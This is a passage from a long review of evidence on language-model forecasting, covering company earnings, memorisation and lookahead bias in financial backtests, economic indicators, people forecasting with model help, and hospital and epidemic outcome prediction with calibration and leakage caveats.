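The answers also depend on what companies choose to report. If a problem occurs but the company never mentions it in a filing, the answer is recorded as "no". The model therefore learns to predict what companies will disclose, which is more useful to an investor reading the next filing than to a customer worried about the problem itself. Some questions were not about risks, such as whether Ceva would announce a new share buyback.

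### Earnings forecasts

Company earnings are a popular test because analysts publish forecasts and companies regularly report the results. The best-known claim that language models can predict earnings comes from Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2024), in *Financial Statement Analysis with Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-4 Turbo balance sheets and income statements without company names or dates, and asked whether earnings would rise or fall the next year. With a simple prompt, the model did no better than the analysts. In a longer prompt, they asked it to identify trends, calculate financial ratios and explain what these implied before answering.

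| Forecaster | Correct direction |
|---|---|
| Assuming last year's change continues | 49% |
| Analysts, within a month of the last results | 53% |
| Analysts, four to six months after the results | 57% |
| GPT-4, simple prompt | 52% |
| GPT-4, step-by-step prompt | 60% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the analysts, who forecast an amount rather than a direction. Suppose a company earned $1.00 per share last year, an analyst forecasts $1.01 and the company earns $0.99. The analyst was only two cents out but counts as wrong, because earnings fell instead of rising.

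A fairer comparison is with a neural network trained on past financial statements to predict the direction. On all 150,678 company-years, the network was right 60.45% of the time and GPT-4 60.31%, so GPT-4 matched a specialised model without any training on the task. Its written analysis also added useful information, since a network that used both the analysis and the figures reached 63.16%.

Language models have done worse at forecasting the amount. *Moneyball GPT's Playbook for Earnings Forecasts* gave 2,344 earnings press releases to GPT-4 and found that its forecasts were less accurate than the analysts' consensus. *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on quarterly filings from 2001 to 2024. The best of them had a smaller error than the median analyst in only 40–43% of cases.

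Those models were also given the analysts' average forecast. Asking them to start from that average and adjust it made their forecasts more like the analysts' but increased their error. Similarly, many systems on ForecastBench did worse than the market price in their prompt. The models in both earnings studies are well behind the leading ones of late 2026, so the results may understate what is now possible. But most of the outcomes in Wang and colleagues' test predate the models' training cutoffs, and any memory of those outcomes should have made the forecasts more accurate.

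### How much financial data models remember

In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) tested whether GPT-4o remembers financial data. They asked it for past figures, giving it little more than the name of the series and a date. The model's training data ended in October 2023.

| Task | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| US unemployment rate, average error | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
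| S&P 500 daily closing level, average error | 0.61% | 16.87% |
| Month and year of a day's front-page headlines | 90% correct | 21% correct |

The last row is a particular problem for backtests that give a model old news, because the model can often infer when the news appeared and its training data may include what happened next.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010, but this did not stop it from using what it had learned about later years. When asked whether US economic growth in a given quarter would exceed 2.5%, it was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% of the time for quarters between 2010 and its training cutoff. Its accuracy was 40% for quarters after the cutoff, though there were only about half a dozen of them.

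Removing names and dates, a common alternative, does not always stop a model from recognizing the company. GPT-4o identified the furniture company Ethan Allen, and the correct quarter and year, from a transcript with the names, numbers, places and dates removed. It also identified the company in every masked call from Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Wang and colleagues argue that their models were not relying on recall, because the models' scores were still linked to share returns after company names and dates were hidden. This is weak evidence, because models can sometimes identify a company without those details.

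Kim and colleagues have a better defence against the charge of memorisation, because standardised figures contain fewer clues than a transcript. When they asked GPT-4 to identify the company and year, it named the right company 0.07% of the time and almost always guessed a year from 2019 to 2021. Its forecasts were also less accurate during the financial crisis of 2008–09 and in 2020, when a model that had memorised the outcomes should have done well. Lopez-Lira and colleagues reply that failing to identify a company doesn't rule out memorisation, since other prompts might reveal it. Data from before the model's training cutoff can't settle the disagreement.

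A prompt can also make the problem worse. In *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth*, Cao, Jiang and Xu (2026) asked a model to rate the sentiment of financial text. When they told it that the ratings would be used to predict returns or earnings, the ratings shifted towards that goal and the predictions improved for dates before the cutoff.

### Results from after the training cutoff

In 2023, the one later year Kim and colleagues tested, GPT-4 predicted the direction of earnings correctly 58.96% of the time, and the neural network 59.10%. This supports their main finding that GPT-4 can match a specialised model, although one year covers only one set of economic conditions. Their simulated trading profits cover 1968 to 2021, so the 2023 test doesn't support them in the same way.

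Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, measured how much memory contributes to predictions of share returns. They gave Llama 3.3 70B a company's name and a date, and asked whether its share price went up or down that day, with "unknown" as a third option. The recall score is

P("up") + P("down").

A score near 1 means the model strongly favors one direction even without being given any news. For Kodak on 29 July 2020, the day its shares soared after news of a government loan, the model put the probability of a rise at about 99.99%.

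Gao and colleagues then had the model rate 91,357 news headlines from 2012 to 2023 as good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for the share price. The rise in the next day's return for each one-step improvement in the rating was, in percentage points,

0.141 + 0.162 × recall score.

The ratings were more than twice as informative when the model recalled the outcome with high confidence (0.303) as when it had no recall (0.141).

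In 2024, after the model's cutoff, recall scores fell almost to zero, but the headline ratings still predicted returns. Each one-step increase in rating predicted a return 0.436 percentage points higher. This was a larger difference than before the cutoff, though a single year could be unusual. The result is good evidence that language models can extract real information from news, but the estimate doesn't include trading costs, so it doesn't show that trading on the ratings would be profitable.

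The same test on companies' investment spending gave a weaker result. Each one-step increase in the model's rating of an earnings call predicted that spending, as a share of assets, would be 0.547 percentage points higher before the cutoff and 0.230 points higher after it, which is still statistically significant. Gao and colleagues had to use a slightly different comparison for the later period, so memory may not explain the whole drop.

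*The Information Content of News Embeddings* (2026) covers a longer period after the cutoff. It used Llama 2 to convert news into lists of numbers called embeddings, and a statistical model to build monthly share portfolios from them. From 2023 to 2025, after Llama 2's cutoff, the portfolios had a Sharpe ratio of 2.57. This is the average return in excess of a risk-free investment, divided by the volatility of that excess return, and a value above 2 is very high. Portfolios built with RoBERTa, a much smaller model from 2019, had a ratio of 1.70.

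With only 35 months of data, the 95% confidence interval around 2.57 runs from about 1.3 to 3.9, assuming monthly returns are independent. The signal was probably real, but Llama 2's lead over RoBERTa is uncertain. One part of that lead had largely disappeared by 2021, before Llama 2's training cutoff, so the cutoff cannot explain that decline.

These are among the more careful studies. *The New Quant* (Fu, 2025) surveyed more than fifty studies of financial prediction and trading, and found that they did not consistently check for leakage or report trading costs. *Caution Ahead*, a paper from the University of Chicago's business school, attributes much of the apparent superiority of AI models in accounting and finance to artefacts of the models.

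### Inflation and other economic figures

The best evidence on forecasting economic figures comes from a live test in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Four models with web search estimated 16 US indicators every hour until their official release. The releases ran from December 2025 to May 2026. The study compared the estimates mainly with the median forecast in Bloomberg's survey of professional economists.

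The study weights the indicators by their usual effect on share prices. It takes the gap between the model's estimate and the economists' consensus, and calculates how far US share prices usually move after a surprise of that size. It then compares this predicted move with the actual one around the release. If E is the sum of squared errors in the predicted moves,

score = (E of the consensus − E of the model) / (E of the consensus + E of the model).

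The economists' consensus scores 0 and perfect predictions score 1. GPT-5 scored +0.004, about the same as the consensus. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two Qwen models scored somewhat lower. An automatic ARIMA model beat only the smaller Qwen model, but it was fitted at the start of each period and never updated.

Matching the consensus is impressive, though the models had an advantage in timing. The economists gave their forecasts during the final week, while a model could still revise its estimate in the last hour. A model could also have found the economists' forecasts online, but Zhao and colleagues ran three tests and found no evidence of copying.

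The models did better than the consensus on production and housing but worse on prices and spending. Consumer prices, retail sales and the price index for personal consumption accounted for 87% of the average model's shortfall. In simulated betting on consumer prices, both the consensus and the Cleveland Federal Reserve's estimate beat all four models. The models did better in the bets on economic growth, where three of the four finished ahead of the Atlanta Federal Reserve. But GPT-5's 1,423 hourly bets on the March growth figure all depended on a single release, so they are much weaker evidence than the same number of independent bets would be.

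#### Why bold departures from the consensus lose

A forecast that differs from the consensus is more accurate only if it differs in the right direction and by less than twice the consensus's error. Suppose economists expect inflation of 3.0% and it turns out to be 3.1%. A model's forecast of 3.15% would be closer than the economists' forecast, but a forecast of 3.3% would be further away, even though it correctly put inflation above 3.0%.

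In a second test, in July and August 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a plain prompt made this kind of error. Its forecasts differed from the consensus by an average of 0.97 on a standardised scale, while the actual surprises averaged 0.62. It got the direction right only 38% of the time and scored −0.080. A team of agents, in which one researched and another checked, differed from the consensus by only 0.26 on average, got the direction right 54% of the time and scored +0.020. Two months of releases are too few to show that the team can reliably beat economists, but the comparison is a good reason to stay close to a strong consensus. For inflation, a company can start from the Cleveland Federal Reserve's published estimate.

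### People forecasting with a model's help

In most companies, a person will see the model's forecast and decide what to do with it. Two experiments on this seem to disagree.

In the 991-participant experiment mentioned earlier, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues found that assistants based on GPT-4 Turbo improved accuracy by 24–28% compared with a control group, which used an older, weaker model that gave no direct help with forecasting. One assistant was told to follow the methods of superforecasters. Another was told to be overconfident and neglect base rates, yet it also helped.

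In the other experiment, described in *Harvard Business Review* in 2025, more than 300 managers and executives forecast Nvidia's share price a month ahead. Some then consulted ChatGPT, while others discussed the question with their peers. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic, and their revised forecasts were less accurate than those of the discussion groups.

The comparison groups explain part of the difference. The first experiment tested whether a good assistant improves forecasts more than a poor one, and the second tested whether ChatGPT improves them more than talking to other managers does. Both results could be true, because discussion can improve forecasts too. The first experiment also used assistants set up for forecasting, while the executives used an ordinary chatbot.

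The questions also differed, because Schoenegger's participants forecast several outcomes, whereas every executive forecast the same share price. A share price already reflects most public information, so ChatGPT had little to add, and optimistic executives would have looked skilled if Nvidia's shares had risen more. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that a chatbot can make people more confident without making them better informed, but weak evidence that it harms business forecasts in general.

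Neither experiment had employees forecast their own company's figures over months of ordinary work, and there appears to be no published field experiment from 2026 that did.

### Which findings carry over to a company's own questions

Benchmark results carry over best to questions that depend on public news, such as whether a tariff will take effect by March or whether a regulator will approve a competitor's drug. The Metaculus tournaments include similar questions, so a company could reasonably expect a specialised system with search to do well on its own questions of this kind over a few months.

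The results are a poorer guide when the important facts are private. Whether a software project will finish on time may depend on a resignation that only two managers know about. Even a model with access to internal files has to locate the right one, and research agents have had difficulty doing this when the evidence is scattered. The amount of public information also matters. *Moneyball GPT's Playbook for Earnings Forecasts* found that GPT-4 did significantly better for companies with good disclosure, and Kim and colleagues found it less accurate for smaller companies. Forecasts may be less accurate for a small private supplier that publishes almost nothing.

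Company questions also rarely have a market price. Without one, ForecastBench's own models did little better than always answering 50%, so a score earned with prices is weak evidence of how a model will do on an internal question. Good search can partly make up for a missing price, but only if the relevant information is online. For earnings and economic figures, the consensus among analysts or economists plays a similar role to the price, but there is no such consensus on one shop's sales.

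Training a model on a company's own past outcomes is harder because there are fewer of them. In the supply study, the model did worse than the base rate before training and better after training on 4,972 questions. A manufacturer that reviews 40 suppliers every quarter gets 160 outcomes a year, so it would need about 31 years to collect as many. It could train on public data instead, but a model that predicts disruption in the furniture trade may not predict which furniture supplier will deliver late.

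Private data have one advantage for testing, because a model is unlikely to have memorised a company's unpublished sales. But its training data may still cover the events that affected those sales. For example, a model trained on text about the pandemic could predict a collapse in a restaurant chain's sales for April 2020 without having seen the chain's accounts.

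## Clinical and public health predictions

Predictions about hospital patients usually concern death during the stay, readmission within 30 days of discharge or length of stay. Hospitals have thousands of past cases with recorded outcomes, so a language model should be compared with statistical methods trained on those cases. Staff can use the predictions to decide which patients to watch closely and which to call after discharge, and to estimate how many beds will be free.

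A prediction that a hospital patient will die is useful only if it comes early enough to change the patient's care. A prediction made 24 hours after admission can do so, but one made from the complete record of the stay comes too late. Predicting from the complete record is also much easier, because the last readings before a death often indicate the outcome.

Much of the public research relies on anonymised records from a single hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The MIMIC-III database covers intensive care there from 2001 to 2012, and MIMIC-IV extends to 2022. Agreement among five studies of these patients is weaker evidence than agreement among five studies from different hospitals.

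### Why exam scores do not settle the question

Language models do well on medical exams, but exam questions include the facts that point to one correct answer. Whether a patient returns to hospital also depends on local and personal circumstances that a textbook can't provide, such as who is at home to help and how readily the local hospital admits people.

*MedJev* (Lee, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tests an open model of the same name, small enough to run on a laptop, on medical exam questions and on predictions about patients. The model answered 72.5% of a set of US licensing-exam questions correctly, close to the 74.7% that other researchers reported for GPT-4. But it was clearly worse than gradient-boosted trees at predicting which emergency patients the hospital would admit, even though the trees were trained on at most 1,000 cases. Its probabilities were also much better calibrated on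 the exam questions (expected calibration error 0.03–0.04) than on patients (0.08–0.29).

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, found a similar gap at NYU Langone Health in New York. Several top models on a medical-exam leaderboard predicted hospital outcomes poorly. They also trained their own model on hospital notes and tested it during training. Its reading comprehension improved as it processed more text, but its predictions of patient outcomes stayed close to chance until they trained it on cases with known outcomes.

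### Structured records

In *REACT-LLM*, Wang, You and colleagues (2025) gave 15 language models structured records from intensive care (tables of diagnoses, drugs, vital signs and laboratory results) without training them on the task. They compared the results with those of six conventional methods trained on 6,600 patients. The table shows the best AUROC on MIMIC-III among the language models and among the conventional methods.

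| Outcome | Best language model | Best conventional method |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.870 | 0.909 |
| Sepsis in intensive care | 0.689 | 0.823 |
| Stay of more than 14 days | 0.712 | 0.855 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.523 | 0.733 |

The conventional methods ran on default settings, so tuning them might have widened the gap. In predicting readmission, most of the language models scored below 0.5, meaning they ranked patients slightly worse than chance.

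*ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on MIMIC-IV and found the same pattern. Using structured records, GPT-5 predicted death with an AUROC of 0.813 and readmission with an AUROC of 0.657. The best conventional models for this kind of data, trained on the full dataset, scored 0.943 and 0.825.

The ranking changed when the conventional methods were trained on only ten patients, five with the outcome and five without. The best of them scored 0.800 for predicting death, and GPT-4o scored 0.860. The study reports GPT-4o's result as zero-shot, but the prompt included example patients. Without those examples, GPT-4o scored 0.762, below the 0.800 of the best conventional method.

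This is weak evidence for three reasons. Only 17 of the 200 test patients died, so by a standard approximation the 95% confidence interval around 0.860 extends about 0.11 either way. The records covered the whole stay, so nobody could have used the predictions as an early warning. On the study's other dataset, of COVID-19 patients, a conventional method with ten examples scored 0.994, which left the language models almost no room to do better.

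#### Better evidence from small datasets

Bigan and Dufour (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, give a more careful answer for small datasets. They used three patient datasets published after the training cutoffs of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, and tested each method on 400 patients. The methods had to predict death from sepsis within 30 days, the spread of stomach cancer to the lymph nodes, and the type of acute leukaemia.

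With ten example patients in the prompt, the language models had AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.94. The conventional methods, which included the table model TabPFN, needed about 50 patients to do as well. The language models' lead was statistically significant with 10 or 20 patients for sepsis and stomach cancer, but only with 10 for leukaemia.

The language models' advantage came from their medical knowledge. When Bigan and Dufour replaced names such as "creatinine" with codes and rescaled the numbers, the models did no better than the conventional methods. TabLLM's early lead on small tables had a similar explanation.

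Only the sepsis task is a forecast, since the other two concern a condition the patient already has. Bigan and Dufour also work for TinyPred, a company with an interest in prediction from small datasets. A hospital with only 20 past cases would have no large test set to check whether the model works on its own patients.

### Free-text notes

Doctors and nurses write down much that is never entered in a table, and language models are well suited to reading it. Zhu and colleagues tested several models on notes in the MIMIC-III database from the first 24 hours of a patient's stay. Without training on the task, DeepSeek-R1 predicted death with an AUROC of 0.908 and GPT-5 with an AUROC of 0.898. GatorTron, an older language model for clinical text that the researchers had fine-tuned on the task, scored 0.880.

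The newer models received up to 8,192 tokens of notes per patient, while GatorTron received at most 512, so some of their lead may come from having more to read. However, GatorTron had the advantage that its original training data included MIMIC-III notes. Only 20 of the 200 test patients died, so a difference of 0.028 is well within chance. The result is reasonable evidence that a general model can match a specialised one on early notes, but not that it is better.

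The same study reports a much higher AUROC of 0.979 for death, but the models read discharge summaries, which doctors write after the outcome, so this result is not a forecast. The researchers deleted words such as "deceased", but a summary can still reveal a death by describing a decision to stop treatment. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this leakage and describe the task as classifying documents.

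Discharge summaries are a fair source for predicting readmission because they exist by the time the patient leaves. OpenAI's o3-mini-high scored 0.876 on this task, far above the other readmission results. However, the study counted deaths within 30 days of discharge as readmissions, and deaths may be easier to predict. Researchers should repeat the test on more than 200 patients before a hospital relies on the result.

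More information did not always help. When predicting readmission, GPT-5 scored 0.863 from the summary alone, but 0.738 when the prompt also contained the structured record. A hospital that adds every available field to a prompt could therefore make its predictions worse.

### Training on a hospital's own records

Jiang and colleagues provide the strongest evidence on what training adds. They trained Lang1, a 1-billion-parameter model, on 80 billion tokens of NYU Langone records and 627 billion tokens of web text, then fine-tuned it on five tasks: readmission, death, length of stay, coding of other illnesses, and whether an insurer would refuse a claim. The test patients came from 2024, later than any of the data used to build the model.

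| Model | Parameters | Trained on the tasks | Mean AUROC | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lang1 | 1 billion | Yes | 0.852 | 0.767–0.959 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama | 70 billion | Yes | 0.805 | 0.704–0.915 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | No | 0.725 | 0.604–0.942 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | Yes | 0.724 | 0.644–0.788 |
| GPT-4o | Undisclosed | No | 0.595 | 0.494–0.698 |

The exception was predicting death, on which DeepSeek R1 scored 0.942 without any training for the task, only 0.017 below Lang1. It scored no more than 0.711 on the other four tasks. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this is because published medical literature describes the signs of approaching death in much the same terms as hospital notes do. No comparable literature exists for insurers' refusals.

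GPT-4o's score may be slightly too low, because the researchers had to estimate its probabilities from repeated answers. The leading models of late 2026 are well ahead of GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 and might narrow the gap. But the 70-billion-parameter model also trailed Lang1 after training on the same tasks, so size alone did not make up for the lack of clinical notes.

Few hospitals could copy this. The readmission task alone had up to 362,259 labelled discharge notes, and building Lang1 cost about $180,000 in computing. A smaller hospital might instead use a model built elsewhere. In predicting readmission for the Boston patients in MIMIC-III, Lang1 did only 1.2 percentage points worse after fine-tuning on New York patients than after fine-tuning on Boston patients.

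#### Words instead of codes

Gupta, Delaney and Russo (2026), in *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks*, show that training can greatly improve the same model's predictions. Without further training, Mistral-7B was little better than chance on four MIMIC-IV outcomes, with AUROCs of 0.528 to 0.627. The researchers then wrote out each patient's record in words, trained the model on these histories and fine-tuned it on each outcome. Its AUROC for death in hospital rose from 0.627 to 0.932, compared with 0.868 for XGBoost.

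Mistral's lead over XGBoost comes partly from its inputs. XGBoost received only counts of medical codes, while Mistral also received laboratory values, and removing those values made Mistral perform worse. A better comparison is with CLMBR-T, a specialised model trained on data from 2.57 million patients, which scored 0.915 after fine-tuning.

The written descriptions improved the model's predictions. When the researchers replaced them with codes and repeated the training with the same Mistral model, its AUROC for predicting death in intensive care fell from 0.887 to 0.772.

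#### Training on questions written from the notes

Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026), in *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events*, applied the method from their supply-disruption study to MIMIC-III. They split each patient's notes at a random time before discharge. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote questions from the earlier notes, such as whether the patient would need dialysis, and answered them from the later ones. The researchers trained gpt-oss-120b on 6,400 questions and tested it on another 500 about different patients.

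| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the past rate (24.8%) | 0.1996 | – | – |
| Untrained gpt-oss-120b | 0.1994 | 0.1269 | 0.699 |
| GPT-5 | 0.1457 | 0.0422 | 0.795 |
| Trained gpt-oss-120b | 0.1453 | 0.0398 | 0.799 |

The untrained model ranked patients fairly well, but its calibration was so poor that its Brier score was no better than the base rate's. Training fixed the calibration and improved the ranking. Of the 50 events each model rated most likely, about 32 happened for the untrained model and 42 for the trained one.

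GPT-5 did just as well with no training on the task, as the difference of 0.0004 on 500 questions is negligible. The questions came from only about 50 hospital stays, which makes the comparison even less precise. Turtel and colleagues acknowledge that either model may have seen MIMIC-III data in its original training. They did not compare the models with regression or gradient-boosted trees, so the study can't show whether a hospital would do better with a conventional method.

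### MedJev and its overlap with the test data

MedJev, the model that did well on exam questions, produces no written reasoning, and its probabilities come from the answer tokens. Its developers adapted a version of the open model Qwen3.5-9B using MIMIC-IV notes, but did not train it on the outcomes in the test. The table gives AUROCs for five outcomes in records from the same hospital as the notes.

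| Outcome | MedJev | Original Qwen3.5-9B | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.926 | 0.899 | 0.902 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.671 | 0.650 | 0.684 |
| Stay of more than 7 days | 0.688 | 0.664 | 0.719 |
| Admission, predicted two hours after arrival | 0.742 | 0.769 | 0.824 |
| Admission, predicted at triage | 0.745 | 0.756 | 0.809 |

MedJev's lead over XGBoost in predicting death is not statistically significant, and XGBoost was trained on only 1,000 cases, which would include about 22 deaths, although the database had more than 265,000 admissions available for training. XGBoost's lead on both admission tasks is significant. Lee and colleagues suggest that death depends mostly on how ill a patient is, while admission also depends on local policy and available resources.

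The MIMIC-IV notes used in the adaptation are discharge summaries from the hospital that supplied the test patients. If the notes included those patients, their outcomes may have leaked into MedJev's training data. The paper's discussion of its limitations does not mention this.

The original Qwen model, which had no such adaptation, still scored 0.899 on death, so the overlap probably explains at most 0.027 of MedJev's score. The adaptation also made predictions of admission worse, whereas memorising patients should have improved them, since a patient has a discharge summary only after an admission. Heavy memorisation is therefore unlikely, but the safest reading is that an untrained 9-billion-parameter model roughly matches XGBoost with 1,000 cases on death and trails it on admission.

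#### How many cases the recalibration needed

MedJev's estimates of the risk of death were far too high. It gave patients an average risk of 31.2%, but only 2.6% died, for an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.286. Recalibration on local patients reduced the ECE to 0.007.

According to the paper's abstract, 50 to 200 labelled cases are enough, but the detailed results are less impressive. With 50 cases, the ECE for death was about 0.03. With 200, it ranged from 0.014 to 0.064 across the yes-or-no outcomes, so the figure of 0.007 must have needed more than 200 cases.

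An ECE of 0.03 is poor for an outcome this rare, because the average error is larger than the average risk. Fifty cases are also very few to learn from. At the database's overall death rate of 2.2%, a random sample of 50 admissions contains about one death on average, and a third of such samples contain none.

### When a good ranking hides a wrong risk

A hypothetical ward shows what errors like MedJev's mean in practice. Of its 1,000 patients, 20 die, so the average risk is 2%. A model sorts the patients into three groups.

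| Forecast risk | Patients | Deaths | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 100 | 16 | 16% |
| 40% | 300 | 3 | 1% |
| 20% | 600 | 1 | 0.2% |

The forecasts rank patients well. The tenth of patients with the highest forecasts includes 16 of the 20 deaths, and the AUROC is 0.90. But the average forecast is 31%, about fifteen times the true rate of 2%. The Brier score is 0.116, which is worse than the 0.020 obtained by forecasting 2% for every patient.

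Suppose a senior doctor has to review every patient on the ward whose forecast risk is above 10%. With the raw forecasts, that means all 1,000 patients, so the model saves no work. A family told that a relative has a 40% chance of dying would also be misinformed, since the true risk is 1%.

Recalibration solves both problems here. With a = 2.2 and b = −3.55, the formula used earlier turns the three forecasts into about 16%, 1.2% and 0.1%. The doctor then reviews 100 patients, including 16 of the 20 who will die. The AUROC is still 0.90, so readers of a study that reports only AUROC could not tell whether a hospital was using the useless forecasts or the useful ones.

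### How much the prompt matters

Changing the prompt can change how many patients a model flags as likely to die without much changing how it ranks them by risk. In *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.3 Instant 18 facts about each of 435 intensive-care patients in Taiwan with bleeding in the brain, 86 of whom died. They used four prompts to ask for each patient's chance of death, and counted any answer of 50% or more as an alarm. The counts below were calculated from the published rates, so they may be off by one.

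| Method | AUROC | Deaths with an alarm (of 86) | False alarms (of 349 survivors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.874 | 83 | 154 |
| Prompt with example patients | 0.861 | 85 | 216 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.868 | 77 | 123 |
| Examples and reasoning | 0.864 | 77 | 115 |
| XGBoost | 0.913 | 50 | 17 |

The four prompts had almost the same AUROC, but the number of false alarms ranged from 115 to 216. One likely reason is that all the example patients had died, which may have led the model to expect death more often. Kuo and colleagues ran each prompt once, so ordinary variation between runs may explain some of the difference.

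XGBoost, trained on data from 1,016 similar patients, ranked patients by risk of death better than GPT-5.3 did with any prompt. XGBoost missed 36 deaths at the 50% cut-off, but at a fairer cut-off of about 16%, it correctly identified 83% of deaths and 83% of survivors. The best cut-offs for GPT-5.3 were between 74% and 88%, so a 50% estimate from it did not correspond to an even chance of death.

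Wording can matter even more when the model has to answer yes or no. In *Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death*, Shah-Mohammadi, Millar and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o the first day's notes on intensive-care patients with acute kidney failure. They told it to answer "Yes" if the note suggested that the patient was "at risk" of death, which is true of almost anyone in intensive care with failing kidneys. The model answered "Yes" for 93% of the patients who died, but "No" for only 13% of those who survived.

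The test used about equal numbers of deaths and survivors, which makes the alarms look more informative than they would be on a ward. In the full patient group from which the researchers drew the sample, 19.3% died. At the same error rates, GPT-4o would have flagged 88% of that group. About 20% of the flagged patients would have died, which is close to the overall death rate, so staff would have learned almost nothing from an alarm.

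### Comparison with clinicians

Direct comparisons between language models and doctors are rare and small. In *A Multimodal Deep Learning Framework for Predicting ICU Deterioration*, López Alcaraz, López Moran and colleagues (2026) asked four clinicians, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to predict four outcomes for 20 intensive-care patients from MIMIC-IV. They compared the clinicians and the language models with their own specialised model, which is not a language model and was trained on the hospital's laboratory data, vital signs and heart traces.

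For each person and outcome, the researchers checked whether the yes-or-no answers were better or worse than the specialised model could achieve.

| Forecasters | Better than the specialised model | About equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four clinicians | 2 of 16 | 5 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Two language models | 1 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The clinicians and the language models did about equally well, but 20 patients are far too few to show that they are equal. At the database's death rate, only about three of the 20 would have died. The clinicians also worked from a document instead of examining the patient. Two of the outcomes, drugs to raise blood pressure and mechanical ventilation, were treatment decisions, which the specialised model had an advantage in predicting because it had learned the hospital's usual practice.

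Clinicians and language models both predicted better when they received the specialised model's probabilities. The sum of sensitivity and specificity (for mortality, the shares of deaths and of survivors correctly predicted) rose by 12 percentage points for the clinicians and 16 for the language models. A hospital that already has a good statistical model therefore has reason to test giving its output to a language model.

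Unlike XGBoost, a language model can explain its prediction in writing, but the explanation does not guarantee that the prediction is sound. Zhu and colleagues asked five clinicians to rate explanations from 1 to 5. Explanations for predictions of death based on discharge summaries scored 4.30 for accuracy and safety, but those for readmission scored 2.80. In 28% of the 60 false alarms they reviewed, the explanation cited facts that were missing from the record or contradicted it. A doctor could catch such errors by checking the explanation against the record, but this would take longer than reading a risk score.

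### Forecasting epidemics

Public health agencies need forecasts for whole populations, such as how many people with influenza will need a hospital bed in two weeks. A language model might help by reading information that is hard to put into numbers, such as a new rule on school closures.

PandemicLLM, an early system of this kind, turns a numerical forecast into a reading task, according to the review *Human Mobility in Epidemic Modeling* (2025). Its prompt combines the text of public health policies, data on virus variants and recent case figures. The developers fine-tuned the model to choose a category for the trend in COVID-19 hospital admissions one and three weeks ahead. Categories are easier to predict than exact numbers, but hospitals need numbers to decide how many beds to open.

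In *EpiLLM*, Gong, Zheng and Gu (2025) instead convert case counts and people's movements into a language model's internal format. They report significantly better forecasts than existing methods on past COVID-19 data. As with the hybrid systems for ordinary number series, a simpler version without the language model might have done as well.

Makkuni and Joshi (2026) ran a more direct test in *Context-Aware Hospitalization Forecasting Evaluations for Decision Support using LLMs*. They gave a language model the last eight weekly COVID-19 figures for each of 60 Pennsylvania counties and asked for the next one. The forecasts followed the broad trend but did not consistently beat simple methods, such as repeating last week's figure.

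That simple method was especially hard to beat here because each weekly figure was a 14-day average, so consecutive figures shared about half their data. Still, the model had no consistent advantage even though the figures came from the first two years of the pandemic, which its training data probably covered.

Makkuni and Joshi also used the language model in a smaller role. It predicted next week's intensive-care beds, ventilator use and internet searches for loss of smell, and a standard statistical model used these predictions to forecast the number of hospital patients. Adding the language model's predictions reduced the statistical model's large errors in several settings, but the combination did not always beat the simpler methods.

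*Auditable Context-Aware HFMD Forecasting with Structured LLM Agents* (2025) uses a similar division of labour for hand, foot and mouth disease, a common childhood infection. One agent assesses how outside events will affect transmission, another forecasts the average number of cases, and a fixed formula adds the range. With Qwen3-235B, the average error was 4.1 and the ranges contained every outcome, which suggests they were too wide. With GPT-5.1, the average error was 4.4 and the ranges contained 85% of outcomes.

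#### Live tests

All of this evidence except the live contests comes from past epidemics. The CDC's FluSight contest is a better test because teams submit forecasts of influenza admissions every week before the figures exist. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) reports on Influpaint, an entrant that adapts an image-generation method and is not a language model. It ranked ninth of 17 in the 2022–23 season. In 2024–25 it ranked first of 36 on absolute error but 11th on a score relative to a simple baseline, so rankings can depend on the measure used even in a live contest.

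Language models have had their best live results writing forecasting programs. The programs described earlier matched or beat the CDC's combined forecasts for three diseases in the 2025–26 season. For an agency with good weekly data, current evidence favors using a language model to write and improve the statistical model over asking it to predict the number of admissions directly.

### From accurate predictions to better care

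Researchers use "prospective" in more than one sense. Zhu and colleagues call their test on first-day notes prospective because the notes came before the outcome, but the patients had left hospital years before the test, so it was a backtest. In the stricter sense, a prospective test runs live on current patients. Jiang and colleagues report that NYUTron, an earlier NYU Langone model, was deployed prospectively. They also report that it beat conventional models by 5 to 15 percentage points of AUROC across its tasks.

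To find out whether patients benefit, researchers need to do more than test accuracy live. They need to give the predictions to a randomly chosen group of clinicians or wards and compare deaths or readmissions with those in a group that doesn't receive them. None of the patient-level studies above made this comparison, so they can't show whether using a language model would save lives.

An accurate model can fail to help if staff already know which patients are in danger or have no treatment to offer them. Past records can also mislead. If doctors recognised that a patient was close to death and saved her, she is recorded as a survivor. A model trained on such records may rate similar patients as low risk, and staff who trusted it might withhold the care those patients need to survive.

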